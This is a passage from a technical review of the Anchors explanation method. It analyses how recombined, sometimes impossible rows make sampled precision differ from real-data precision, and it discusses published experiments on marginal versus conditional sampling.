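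Ribeiro and colleagues also use the guarantee to argue that conflicts between anchors should be rare. This argument can be made exact when precision is measured on real data. Suppose two rules predict different labels, have coverages c₁ and c₂, and are each at least 95% precise on real data. Any real row that satisfies both rules is a failure for at least one of them, so such rows make up at most 0.05 · (c₁ + c₂) of the data.

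Sampled precision doesn't limit how much two rules with opposite predictions can overlap, because each rule's failures are counted on a different set of made-up rows. In the hospital example, "treated" is a perfect rule for "not flagged", and "diagnosed" passes as a rule for "flagged". If both had a real-data precision of 0.95, they could overlap on at most 1.8 patients in 1,000, but they overlap on 16.

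Siala and colleagues found that conflicts were least common for random forests and most common for logistic regression, and they infer that the quality of anchors depends on how well the model predicts. Recombination could also contribute to the conflicts, and the study's count of conflicts cannot separate the two explanations.

### Same-decision probability

When a rule fixes its features at exact values, its real-data precision is an instance of an older quantity, the same-decision probability. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, use it to measure whether a few features are enough for a prediction. In the present notation,

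SDP(x_S) = P( f(x_S, X_T) = f(x) | X_S = x_S ).

The same-decision probability is the probability that the model makes the same decision as for x when only the values of the features in S are known and the other features follow their conditional distribution given those values. If we know only that a patient in the hospital is diagnosed, this probability is 0.20 for "flagged". In the other example, it is 0.97 for "yes" if we know only A.

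The idea was originally used to decide when to stop collecting evidence (Choi and Van den Broeck, 2018, *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers*). Someone acts if the probability of a condition exceeds a threshold and wants to know whether further tests would change the decision. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) gives the example of judging whether a patient smokes, based on evidence about tuberculosis or cancer and a threshold of 55%. Learning whether the patient has visited Asia could confirm or overturn the judgement. In the original definition, the decision came from the same probability model as the data. Wang and colleagues allow a separate classifier, which makes the quantity applicable to black-box models.

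Anchors has been described as an empirical approximation of the same-decision probability, one that samples perturbed inputs instead of relying on the data distribution. Computing this probability exactly is NP-hard even if both the data distribution and the classifier are naive Bayes models, which treat the features as independent once the class is known.

For this reason, Wang and colleagues work with the expected prediction, EP, which is the model's average output score over the same conditional distribution. Let T now be the score at which the model switches to a positive decision, and U the highest score it can give with the known features fixed. Completions with a negative decision score below T, and all others score at most U, so EP is less than T · (1 − SDP) + U · SDP. Rearranging this gives

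SDP > (EP − T) / (U − T).

With T = 0.5, U = 1 and an expected prediction of 0.9, the same-decision probability must exceed 0.8. The expected prediction also depends on how confident the model is, whereas the same-decision probability counts a score just above the threshold the same as a score of 0.99.

When a rule contains numeric ranges, its real-data precision is an average over all the people in those ranges. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, object to this averaging and also to the sampling, because Anchors measures precision under an "instrumental distribution Q" and not the original one. In their own rules, the same-decision probability has to reach the required level at every point of the range. Suppose a rule covers ages 28 to 37, and the prediction holds for everyone up to 36 but for nobody aged 37. If 37-year-olds make up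 5% of the group, the rule has a real-data precision of 0.95 and meets a 0.95 threshold, yet it fails for every 37-year-old. Anchors would still accept this rule if its sampler preserved all correlations.

### Precision in theoretical work

Much of the theory on anchors concerns real-data precision. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define the "sufficiency" of an explanation as the probability that another case to which it applies gets the same prediction. They show that an anchor's sufficiency equals its precision over μ, a distribution of the instances that arise in practice. Their methods for estimating sufficiency apply to Anchors if the test cases come from μ. If the test cases were recombined rows, the estimates would converge to the sampled precision instead.

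Dasgupta and colleagues also stress that the result depends on the population. An explanation of an animal recogniser that ignores marsupials may be adequate in North America but not in Australia. Likewise, a real-data precision figure from one hospital may not hold in another, even for the same rule and model.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines precision as a share of the data distribution within the rule's region. The paper describes a conditional and a marginal version of SHAP, a method that scores features, and analyses the marginal one because practitioners mainly use it. For anchors it uses only the conditional definition, so its treatment of anchors is further from the software than its treatment of SHAP.

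If a rule's sampled precision is exactly 1 in a table with finitely many possible rows, its real-data precision must also be 1, because recombination can produce every real row that meets the rule. Theorems about perfect anchors therefore apply to such a rule. However, a rule with a real-data precision of 1 can have a lower sampled precision. If B were true in every case with A and in no others, "A" would be a perfect anchor with a sampled precision of 0.50. Also, no finite number of random draws can establish that a sampled precision is exactly 1 and not 0.9999.

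Other papers are less clear about which distribution they use. Sarpong and Commey write the anchor condition as a conditional probability without naming a distribution. Yu and colleagues define precision under the perturbation distribution, which matches the software, but then describe it as the reliability of the rule among inputs that satisfy it. For real inputs, that description is accurate only if the rule's precision on sampled data matches its precision on real data.

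## What a model's answer means on a row that cannot occur

When Anchors tests the rule "Relationship = Husband" on the Adult table, about a third of the model predictions it counts are for rows that list women as husbands. Training never tested the model's predictions on such rows.

A learning algorithm searches for a function with a low loss, which is the average penalty for wrong predictions on the training rows, often plus a penalty for complexity. Two functions that agree on every training row have the same average penalty, even if they differ elsewhere. If they agree on every row that can occur, held-out data cannot distinguish them either, because held-out rows come from the same distribution. A model can therefore be right about every real person and still return either label for a woman listed as a husband. There is no correct label for that row, because no such person exists to have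 an income.

Simple checks do not catch these rows, because each column stays within its usual range and only the combination is new. The model's output for a new combination depends on the type of model.

### How models extend beyond their data

A linear model applies the same coefficients everywhere. If the true relationship is linear and the data determine each coefficient, the model's predictions stay right even in regions without data. But if two columns are copies of each other, the data determine only the sum of their coefficients. The formulas 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ give the same value on every real row, so which one the model learns depends on the complexity penalty. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, point out that lasso tends to put weight on a few columns from a correlated group, while elastic net spreads the weight across the group.

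A decision tree sorts rows by testing one column at a time and predicts from the training rows that end up in the same leaf. The leaves together cover every combination of column values, so an impossible row always lands in one of them, with real rows that share only its results on the tests along that path. For example, a female "husband" gets the prediction for husbands if the tree splits on relationship but never on sex, and the prediction for women if it splits on sex but never on relationship.

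Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied how random forests predict in such regions. (A later version, with Zhou as a third author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.) They generated 200 rows with two columns, x₁ and x₂, each uniform between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The target was x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no effect. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the forests. The predictions followed x₁ alone where there were data, but depended on both columns in the empty corners, where one column is high and the other low. Some trees cover such a corner with a leaf extending from the high end of the data, others with a leaf from the low end, and the forest averages the two. If a classifier's threshold were in the middle of the range, that average could fall on either side of it.

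Neural networks behaved differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks, each with 20 hidden units, on data of the same kind, and the networks disagreed far more in the corners with no data than near the data. Hooker and Mentch suspect that the networks, like polynomials, can swing widely outside the range of the points they fit. Each network still returns one definite answer for an impossible row, but a network from another training run may well return a different answer.

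For a row that cannot occur, the newest tabular models give answers that depend on their pretraining. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) studies TabPFN and TabICL, which it ranks among the best current models for tables. Both are prior-fitted networks, which developers pretrain on millions of synthetic tables. The network then receives a user's training table and new rows, and predicts the new rows' labels in one pass. In effect, it averages over many processes that could have produced the table, giving more weight to those that fit it well. Suppose the table has two identical columns and the label could follow either. Both processes fit equally well, so the prediction for a row in which the columns differ depends on which synthetic tables the developers chose.

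During pretraining, the training rows and the new rows always come from the same process. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these models "can fail silently" when that is no longer true. They tested both models on 14 datasets with various shifts between training and new data. Some shifts reduced accuracy and others were harmless. Every harmful shift remained harmful for a version of TabPFN pretrained on drifting data. The shifts were general changes in the data, not recombined columns, so the results show a weakness that could affect Anchors but do not measure how much.

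### Experiments with shuffled columns

Hooker and Mentch's main experiment concerns permutation importance, an older method that scores a column by shuffling its values among the rows and measuring how much the model's error rises. Anchors creates rows in much the same way when it tests a rule that fixes every column but one. The results are therefore relevant to one kind of recombined row, although they measure the importance of columns, not the precision of rules.

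Hooker and Mentch simulated tables with 2,000 rows and ten columns, each uniform between 0 and 1. The target was a weighted sum of the columns plus slight noise. The weights were 1 for x₁ to x₅, 0 for x₆, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for x₇ to x₁₀. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ was either 0 or 0.9, and all other columns were independent. They ran 50 simulations and averaged the importance ranks.

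Without correlation, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked the columns correctly. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, linear regression still did, but the forests and networks ranked those two above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same weight as x₁ and x₂, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The shuffling was the same for all three, so it cannot be the whole cause. The forests and networks went wrong because of what they had learned, including their predictions for rows in which x₁ and x₂ disagree. Hooker and Mentch add that two correlated columns jointly carry a stronger signal, which leads a forest to split on them more often, so some of the inflation comes from training.

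In a variant, x₁ and x₂ had a weight of 0.8, and the tables had 100 to 5,000 rows. In small tables, even modest correlations pushed these two columns above those with weight 1. More data removed the effect for weak correlations and reduced it for strong ones.

In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) measured extrapolation by shuffling a column and computing how far each changed row was from the training rows in its leaves, since a forest predicts from those rows alone. They compared this distance with the distance after shuffling a column of pure noise. With 500 rows and two columns correlated at 0.75, the distance was clearly larger for both columns than for the noise column, with p-values of at most 0.0002. At a correlation of 0.25, the test gave no clear signal. The test also detects dependence without correlation, such as between the sine and cosine of the same random angle.

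Foote and Krizanc also compare ordinary permutation importance with a conditional version, which shuffles a column only among rows that are similar in the other columns. The ordinary score was much higher at a correlation of 0.75 and only slightly higher at 0.25. They treat the conditional score as correct and the gap as inflation, but a gap appears even when every prediction is right. For an exactly linear model, ordinary importance is proportional to a column's variance, and conditional importance is proportional to the variance that remains once the other columns are known. If two columns are correlated at 0.75, the ordinary score is therefore 2.3 times the conditional one. This makes the gap weaker evidence of extrapolation than the leaf distances.

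The same caution applies to Hooker and Mentch's real-data example, a table of hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high in importance when they shuffled its column without retraining the random forest, but low when they retrained the forest on the shuffled column. A retrained forest can get the same information from other columns, so the low rank may only mean that temperature is replaceable.

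### Two identical columns

The problem is easiest to see when two features are perfectly dependent. Suppose a table has two true-or-false columns that always agree, and both are true in half of the rows. One model answers "yes" when the first column is true, another when the second is true, a third when both are true, and a fourth when at least one is true. All four give the same answer on every real row, so they have the same accuracy on any test set.

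Anchors explains a "yes" for a case in which both columns are true. To test the rule "first column true", it takes the second column's value from a random row, and that column is true in half the rows.

| The model answers "yes" if | Sampled precision of "first" | Sampled precision of "second" | Rule returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first is true | 1.00 | 0.50 | first |
| the second is true | 0.50 | 1.00 | second |
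| both are true | 0.50 | 0.50 | first and second |
| at least one is true | 1.00 | 1.00 | either one alone |

On real data, both one-condition rules have a precision of 1 for all four models. The differences in the table come entirely from rows where one column is true and the other is false, and no such row exists.

Chance can decide which of these models a user gets. Suppose a forest has 101 trees and each tree splits on one of the two columns, chosen at random. If 51 trees use the first column, the majority vote always follows that column, and Anchors returns "first". If the developer retrains the forest with another random seed and 51 trees use the second column, Anchors returns "second", even though no prediction for a real case has changed.

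A logistic regression that penalises squared coefficients gives both columns the same weight. When the columns disagree, it predicts a probability of exactly 0.5, which is the decision boundary. Whether the rule needs one condition or two then depends on how the software treats ties, or on a rounding error in the last digit.

### How far sampled precision can move

The same reasoning applies to any rule. Let q be the share of recombined rows that are impossible. Let a be the share of the possible recombined rows that receive the label of x, and b the same share among the impossible ones. Then

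sampled precision = (1 − q) · a + q · b.

The model's behaviour on real cases determines a but does not constrain b, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Two models that agree on every possible row can therefore differ in sampled precision by as much as q. For the identical columns, q = 0.5 and a = 1, so the sampled precision can be anywhere from 0.50 to 1. The table above contains both extremes.

If q is above 0.05, a rule cannot reach the 0.95 threshold on possible rows alone. For "husband", q is about one third, so the sampled precision can be as low as 0.67 even if the model gives the label of x to every possible recombined row. Anchors will then accept the rule only if the model also gives that label to about 85% of the impossible rows, which list women as husbands.

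Narrow rules allow larger values of q. For example, a table might list people from 100 towns of equal size, each with its own postcode, and a model might predict "yes" for only one town. If the rule fixes the town column to that town, the postcode belongs to a different town in 99% of the recombined rows, so q = 0.99. The sampled precision is 1 if the model uses the town column and 0.01 if it uses the postcode column, even though the two models agree on every real resident. When a rule fixes single values, q cannot exceed 1 − c, where c is the coverage, because a share c of the test rows are unchanged real rows. Here c = 0.01, so q is at its limit.

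A rule can be misleading even when q is small. In the hospital example, q was zero, yet Anchors badly overstated the rule "diagnosed". The bound covers only the part of the result that real data do not determine, so it misses errors that come from sampling possible rows in the wrong proportions.

Measuring q from a table is also hard. A combination may be missing because it is impossible or because the table is too small to contain it, and in a table with many columns most possible combinations are missing. Chen and colleagues mention the same difficulty for methods that condition only on the observed rows. Even in large samples, these methods often assign zero probability to plausible cases. Someone who knows the subject has to say which combinations cannot occur.

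### Two claims about an anchor

Whether impossible rows are a defect depends on what an anchor is supposed to mean. Ribeiro and colleagues first write that, once the rule holds, changes to the other features "do not matter". They then restate this as saying that instances which meet the rule almost always get the same prediction.

The two statements are equivalent when the rule features are independent of the remaining features, but if they are correlated, one can be true and the other false. For example, the model that uses only the second of the identical columns answers "yes" for every real case that meets the rule "first column true", so the claim about matching cases is true. But changing the second column from true to false changes the answer to "no", so the claim about changes is false.

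Marginal sampling tests the claim about changes by measuring how often the model would return this label if we wrote the rule's values into a random person's record. Conditional sampling tests the claim about matching cases by measuring how often the model returns this label for people who already have these values. Predicting the model's output for the next applicant, the kind of task Ribeiro and colleagues gave their students, requires the conditional result. A developer who wants to know which inputs affect the model's output needs the marginal result.

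### The case for unrealistic inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal sampling is right in principle, not just an approximation that is easier to compute. They distinguish between a person's true features and the inputs to the program. Anyone can enter a different marital status into the program and leave the other inputs alone, even though changing a person's actual marital status would change other things about them. The inputs cause the program's output, regardless of how the true features affect each other. Setting some inputs to chosen values to measure their effect doesn't change the other inputs, so those keep their joint distribution from the whole table.

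In the notation of causal inference, do(X_S = x_S) means setting the inputs in S to the values x_S instead of observing them. With Y as the model's output, the result is

E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_T) ],

where X_T comes from the whole table. If Y is 1 whenever the model returns the label of x and 0 otherwise, this is exactly the sampled precision of a rule that fixes single values. On this view, Anchors measures the effect of an intervention, and breaking the link between the columns is part of the measurement.

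Janzing and colleagues illustrate their argument with the same two identical columns and a model f = x₁. They compute Shapley values, which SHAP uses to score features. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to the prediction over all the orders in which the features could become known. The average output is 0.5, and the output for a case with both columns true is 1, so the two scores must add up to 0.5. With conditional expectations, learning x₂ first reveals x₁ and raises the expected output by 0.5, while learning it second adds nothing. The unused column x₂ therefore scores 0.25, the same as x₁. With marginal sampling, x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores zero.

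SHAP's theory used conditional expectations, which its software approximated with marginal ones. Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal expectations are the correct choice and that trying to improve the software with better conditional estimates is a mistake.

Anchors has a similar property. If a rule fixes single values, adding a condition on a column that the model ignores does not change the sampled precision, so any real gain from a further condition is a sign that the model uses that column. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, cite the related result that a variance-based importance measure, computed with marginal draws, is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the column. With conditional draws, the measure would be zero for both of the identical columns, because each determines the other,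 and a user could conclude that the model needs neither.

Marginal sampling can also distinguish between models that agree on every real row. Günther and colleagues judge an explanation by how far it narrows down the possible functions. Conditional precision is always the same for such models, so it can't show which of them is being explained. This matters if the data later change. Suppose the two identical columns come from separate sensors, and one sensor breaks and always reports "false". The model that uses only the other sensor still works, but the model that needs both now always answers "no". Recombined rows would have revealed the difference before the sensor broke.

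Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar case for the unrealistic images they built to test an anchor for "beagle". The network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence when the dog had a human body or was under water. Although no such beagle exists, the images show that the prediction does not require visible legs or a plausible background.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional sampling depends on the application, and they favour marginal sampling for a bank that explains its loan decisions. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the lending website Lending Club, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. They then replaced up to ten features, in order of rank, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much more with the marginal ranking than with the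 conditional one.

The test partly guarantees this result. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value equals the change in the score when that feature alone moves to its average, which is what the experiment measures. A real applicant who raises their income may also change their debt ratio or the amount they want to borrow. The experiment shows which inputs change the bank's score, but an applicant would also need to know which inputs they can change separately.

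### The case for staying near the data

Chen and colleagues report that Frye and colleagues objected to marginal sampling in 2019 because it evaluates the model on "impossible data points" away from real data. Borgonovo and colleagues share the concern, although they cite the result in favour of marginal draws. They note that a shuffled table may contain retired children, or people who finished high school before they were born.

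This matters, according to Wang and colleagues, because users may not care how a model classifies inputs that never occur, and because the usual grounds for trusting a model, its tested accuracy on data like its training data, do not extend to such inputs. The experiments with forests and neural networks support the second point, since the answers in empty regions depended on the type of model and, for networks, on the training run. These answers are still real properties of the trained model, as Janzing and colleagues could reply, but retraining the model may change an explanation based on them even if the new model gives every real person the same answer as before.

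Marginal sampling also does not guarantee that a rule will include all the inputs that matter. The hospital's model uses both diagnosis and treatment, but Anchors accepts "diagnosed" alone. This rule omits treatment, which decides the outcome for every diagnosed patient, so it is a poor guide both to the model's inputs and to its behaviour on those patients.

Sarpong and Commey describe a similar disagreement over SHAP in risk management. In that disagreement, Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values because marginal values can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

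Conditional values can also be better when the model is only a means to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a lasso model to predict it. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values. A lasso model may pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the one that affects the response, while conditional values share the credit among the group. Some of this benefit can also come from choosing a different model. Marginal values improved similarly with elastic net, which spreads the weight across the group during training.

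### Rules on columns the model does not use

Conditional sampling has the opposite weakness, since it can credit a column the model never uses. Chen and colleagues show this with health records from 25,535 people in a US survey. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Marginal Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, but conditional values gave it some because it correlates with the features in the model, and the scores of those features fell.

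The same can happen with a rule. In the earlier table, B is true in 97% of the cases with A. If the model uses only B, then for a case in which both are true, the rule "A" still has a precision of 0.97 with conditional sampling, which passes the threshold, but 0.50 with marginal sampling, which fails. The rule "B" has a precision of 1 with either method.

A search with conditional sampling would not reliably prefer "B". The two precisions differ by only 0.03, which is less than the usual tolerance between candidates, so the bandit algorithm may stop before it finds which is higher. With a wide beam, the search would keep both rules and choose the one with more coverage. If "A" applied to slightly more people than "B" and still passed the threshold, the search would return "A", even though the model ignores the column that rule uses.

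The rule "A" will predict the model's output correctly 97% of the time, but it would be useless as advice because changing A in someone's record has no effect on the prediction. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns of a related problem with importance scores, where conditional shuffling can make a strongly correlated column look much less important than it is.

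Crediting a column the model doesn't use can still be informative. Suppose a bank removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcode, and the two are strongly correlated. A conditional rule might be that applicants from a certain ethnic group are almost always refused. A marginal rule would use postcode instead. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional scores to detect this kind of hidden dependence, though they note that checking which columns correlate with the sensitive one can also reveal it. The ethnicity rule is relevant to someone investigating who gets refused, but an engineer repairing the model needs to know about the postcode.

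## Experiments where the data distribution is known or modelled

The designer of a simulated table chooses the data distribution, so they can draw from it as many rows matching a rule as they need. For real-world data, an accurate fitted probability model can supply these rows. One experiment of each kind compares Anchors with a method that accounts for the dependence between columns. Anchors did badly in both, but recombination is only one possible reason.

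### Half-moons with 100 extra columns

Amoukou and Brunel built a table in which the important features depend strongly on each other. The first two columns, X₁ and X₂, are the coordinates of points on two interlocking half-moons, a standard test shape for classifiers. One moon arches upwards, and the other is the same arch upside down and shifted right. The other 100 columns, Z₁ to Z₁₀₀, are Gaussian. Each moon has its own label, which flips whenever Z₁ is positive, and the other 99 Gaussian columns have no effect. Predicting the label therefore requires knowing the moon and the sign of Z₁, and a single coordinate is often enough to identify the moon.

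They trained a random forest on this table, and it separated the classes almost perfectly (an area under the ROC curve of 99% on 10,000 test rows). They then explained 1,000 test cases with Anchors and with their own Sufficient Rules, which estimate the same-decision probability with a forest. Both methods had to reach a probability of 0.95.

| | Anchors | Sufficient Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of conditions | 10 | 2 |
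| Share of chosen columns that are irrelevant | 48% | 3% |
| Share of relevant columns found | 80% | 100% |

Only three of the 102 columns matter, so at least seven of the columns in a ten-column rule (70%) would be irrelevant. An average of 48% irrelevant columns suggests that many of the Anchors rules were fairly short and a few were very long.

The paper prints the rules for two points whose X₁ and X₂ values differ by at most 0.05:

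- X₁ > −0.03, Z₁ > 0.01, Z₉ > −1.66, Z₄₄ > 1.66 and Z₃₂ ≤ −1.57
- X₁ > 1.04, X₂ ≤ −0.20, Z₁ > 0.01, Z₂₈ > 0.01 and Z₄₅ ≤ −1.57

Sufficient Rules found the same two explanations for both points, one using X₁ and Z₁ and the other using X₂ and Z₁. Amoukou and Brunel take the difference between the Anchors rules as a sign of instability. However, the two points have to be close in only two of the 102 columns. If their Gaussian values differ, a condition such as Z₄₄ > 1.66 may be true of only one point, in which case it could not appear in both rules.

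### Why the rules were so long

The condition "X₂ ≤ −0.20" in the second rule does look like a product of recombination. Apart from noise, only one of the moons extends beyond X₁ = 1, so "X₁ > 1.04" already identifies the moon and the X₂ condition adds nothing for real points. But the sampler takes X₂ from the whole table, where half the values come from the other moon, so it creates points such as (1.5, 0.9) in a region with no data. If the forest assigns some of these points to the other moon, the sampled precision of "X₁ > 1.04" falls, and the search may add the X₂ condition to raise it.

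The irrelevant Gaussian columns need another explanation. Each has a variance of 5.8 and each pair has a covariance of 0.8, so their correlation is only about 0.14. A forest this accurate must also make little use of them, so recombining them causes almost no error. Keeping the correlations when sampling would slightly strengthen the case for choosing these columns. For example, when Z₄₄ is in its top quarter, Z₁ is positive in about 57% of real rows instead of 50%.

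A more likely cause is that the label depends on both the moon and the sign of Z₁, which determines whether the moon's label is reversed. A rule that fixes only one of them leaves the label evenly split. Every rule with one condition therefore has a precision of about 0.50 on both real and recombined rows, whether or not its column is relevant. As a result, the search picks its first condition more or less by chance and cannot drop it later.

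One relevant column stands out only when the rule already contains the other. A search that picked columns blindly would, on average, reach the first of the three relevant ones at about the 26th attempt. Anchors did better, perhaps because its beam search keeps several candidate rules at once, but the problem remains even with a perfect sampler. Sufficient Rules avoid it by trying all combinations of the ten columns on which the forest splits most often, so the comparison changes both the search and the sampler.

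Binning seems to have done less damage. The cuts in the printed rules match the quartiles of their columns, and for Z₁ the middle cut is almost exactly where the label flips. In half-moons without noise, the quartile bins of X₁ and X₂ together always identify the moon, so binning can raise the number of necessary conditions from two to three, but not to ten. It could still contribute to the difference between the neighbours if X₁ is just below 1.04 for one and just above it for the other.

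The first printed rule, "X₁ > −0.03", is true of nearly all of one moon and about half of the other. If the forest follows the true labels, only about two thirds of the real points that meet this rule get the expected label, and by a rough calculation the share is no higher for recombined points. The rule should therefore miss the 0.95 threshold on both kinds of points, and it may be the best candidate from a search that found no rule meeting the threshold.

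Amoukou and Brunel also report that the Anchors rules depend heavily on the random seed, and changing the seed leaves the correlations unchanged. They measured rule length and column choice but not real-data precision, which is easy to simulate when the distribution is known. The experiment is good evidence that Anchors performs poorly on a wide table where columns matter only in combination, but it is weak evidence about correlation.

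### Handwritten 3s and 5s

Wang and colleagues measured precision itself. They trained a forest of six trees to tell handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, and it classified 98.63% of the test images correctly. They converted each image's 784 pixels to black or white. To model the images, they fitted a probabilistic circuit, a type of probability model that can quickly generate new images in which chosen pixels have fixed values.

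They then explained 50 test images with Anchors at a threshold of 0.95. For each explanation, they drew 10,000 images from the circuit with the explanation's pixels fixed and counted how often the forest made the same decision. This estimates the same-decision probability under the circuit, which equals the rule's precision on real data if the circuit is accurate.

| Explanation | Same-decision probability |
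|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.66 |
| Wang and colleagues' method, same number of pixels | 0.86 |
| Wang and colleagues' method, up to 10 pixels | 0.99 |

The two digits are about equally common, so an uninformative explanation would score about 0.50. The Anchors explanations scored closer to 0.50 than to 0.95, and Wang and colleagues call them "quite overconfident".

Whether recombination caused this depends on the sampler. The paper gives the threshold, tolerance and beam width for Anchors but doesn't name the sampler, and neither does a poster by Wang and colleagues on the same work. The Anchors explanations have an average log-probability of −3.29 under the circuit, compared with −6.98 for explanations with up to ten pixels, so they probably consist of a few single pixels. The image version of Anchors fixes whole patches, so Anchors probably treated each image as a table row with 784 columns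 and tested its rules on real 3s and 5s with a few pixels overwritten.

In that case, recombination could account for the whole gap. A log-probability of −3.29 corresponds to a coverage of about 4%. By the formula for rules that fix single values, a rule with this coverage and a real-data precision of 0.66 can have a sampled precision as high as 0.986. For the rule to pass at 0.95, the forest would have to predict the expected digit for about 96% of the images that the sampler altered. This could happen if overwriting a few pixels of a 3 is enough to make the forest classify it as a 5, while real 3s with those pixel values also have other pixels that identify them as 3s.

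But the experiment doesn't show that this happened. The paper doesn't report the precision that Anchors estimated for these rules. If some searches failed to reach 0.95 and returned their best attempt, part of the gap comes from the search. Another part could come from the circuit, which models the joint distribution of 784 pixels with 5,916 parameters. If it misses some of the dependence between pixels, the images it generates are unrealistic too, and the forest's predictions on them may be erratic. The rules could have been checked on real images, since MNIST has more than 11,000 training images of 3s and 5s and a rule with 4% coverage matches several hundred of them.

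Another problem with comparing 0.66 and 0.86 is that Wang and colleagues' method chooses its pixels to maximise the expected prediction under the same circuit used to evaluate the results. This gives it an advantage over any method that doesn't use the circuit, but it doesn't affect the shortfall from 0.95 to 0.66.

The size of that shortfall is also a poor guide to what to expect on ordinary tables, because neighbouring pixels in a handwritten digit depend on each other far more than most columns in a census do. On the Adult table, with the same kind of circuit and forest, Anchors explanations reached 0.98.

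### Columns that contain only noise

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested Anchors on simulated data with known correlations, using settings close to Alibi's defaults, including quartile bins and a beam width of 1. There were 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 64 pixels. The class affects pixels on the left side, and a shared disturbance unrelated to the class affects pixels in the upper left and upper right corners. The upper-right pixels are suppressor variables. They contain no information about the class by themselves, but a model can use them to subtract the disturbance from the upper-left pixels.

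The model was a logistic regression. Anchors often chose pixels in the upper right, and Wilming and colleagues rank it among the worst methods they tested, along with two based on shuffling columns. But they count a pixel as important only if it is associated with the class. The regression does use the suppressor pixels, so Anchors was not wrong to include them if explanations are judged by what the model depends on.

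A version with two columns shows what recombination could contribute. Let X₁ be signal plus noise and X₂ the same noise alone, with signal and noise independent and standard normal. The correlation between the columns is 0.71. The model answers "yes" when X₁ − X₂ is positive, which is exactly when the signal is positive. For a case with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1, the precisions are:

| Rule | Real-data precision | Sampled precision |
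|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| X₂ = −1 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

In real cases, the noise column X₂ alone does not help predict the model's answer. It looks useful in recombined rows because the sampler pairs a low X₂ with X₁ values from the whole table, so X₁ − X₂ is usually positive. This can lead Anchors to pick suppressor columns early. But even with a sampler that kept the correlation, Anchors might add X₂ in the second round because X₁ alone is not precise enough. Wilming and colleagues varied the strength of the signal but not the correlation, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

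### Changing only the correlation

None of the three experiments includes a control in which the columns keep their own distributions but no longer depend on each other. Shuffling each column separately would produce such a table, and recombined rows would then follow its data distribution exactly. The model would have to stay fixed, because a forest retrained on shuffled half-moons would have almost nothing to learn, and any change in the rules could come from the new forest.

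The expected result is easy to calculate when the model is a fixed formula. In one example, two columns, X₁ and X₂, are standard normal with correlation ρ. The model outputs "yes" when X₁ + X₂ is positive, and the rule is "X₁ = 1". The sampler draws X₂ from the whole table, so the sampled precision is Φ(1) for any ρ, where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. The real-data precision is Φ(√((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))).

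| Correlation ρ | Sampled precision | Real-data precision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.85 | 0.84 | above 0.99 |

When the correlation is 0.14, as it is between the Gaussian columns in the half-moons table, the error is only 0.03, even though this model uses both columns. When the correlation is 0.60, the sampler would reject a rule that meets the 0.95 threshold. A negative correlation makes the rule look better than it is. If the model instead subtracts one column from the other, as in the noise example, a positive correlation makes the rule look better than it is, and a negative correlation does the opposite.

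Two experiments from 2026 vary the correlation directly, though with other explanation methods. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) simulated tables with eight Gaussian columns, setting the correlation between every pair to 0, 0.30, 0.60 or 0.85. A separate setting controlled how much the columns interact, so that the effects of correlation and interaction could be distinguished, which the half-moons table does not allow. They judged an explanation by how well it could reconstruct the model's predictions on new data.

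One of Selbæk and Hammer's methods, the partial dependence plot, is close to Anchors. It sets one column to a value, leaves the others as they are in the data and averages the model's predictions, which is like testing a one-condition rule on recombined rows. Selbæk and Hammer prove that the sum of these averages is the best summary of the model possible without interaction terms if the columns are independent, and that this guarantee fails if they are dependent. Partial dependence plots did slightly better than SHAP on simulated tables with independent columns, but worse on real tables with dependent columns. Real tables differ from simulated ones in more than their correlations, so this reversal suggests that dependence matters but doesn't isolate its effect.

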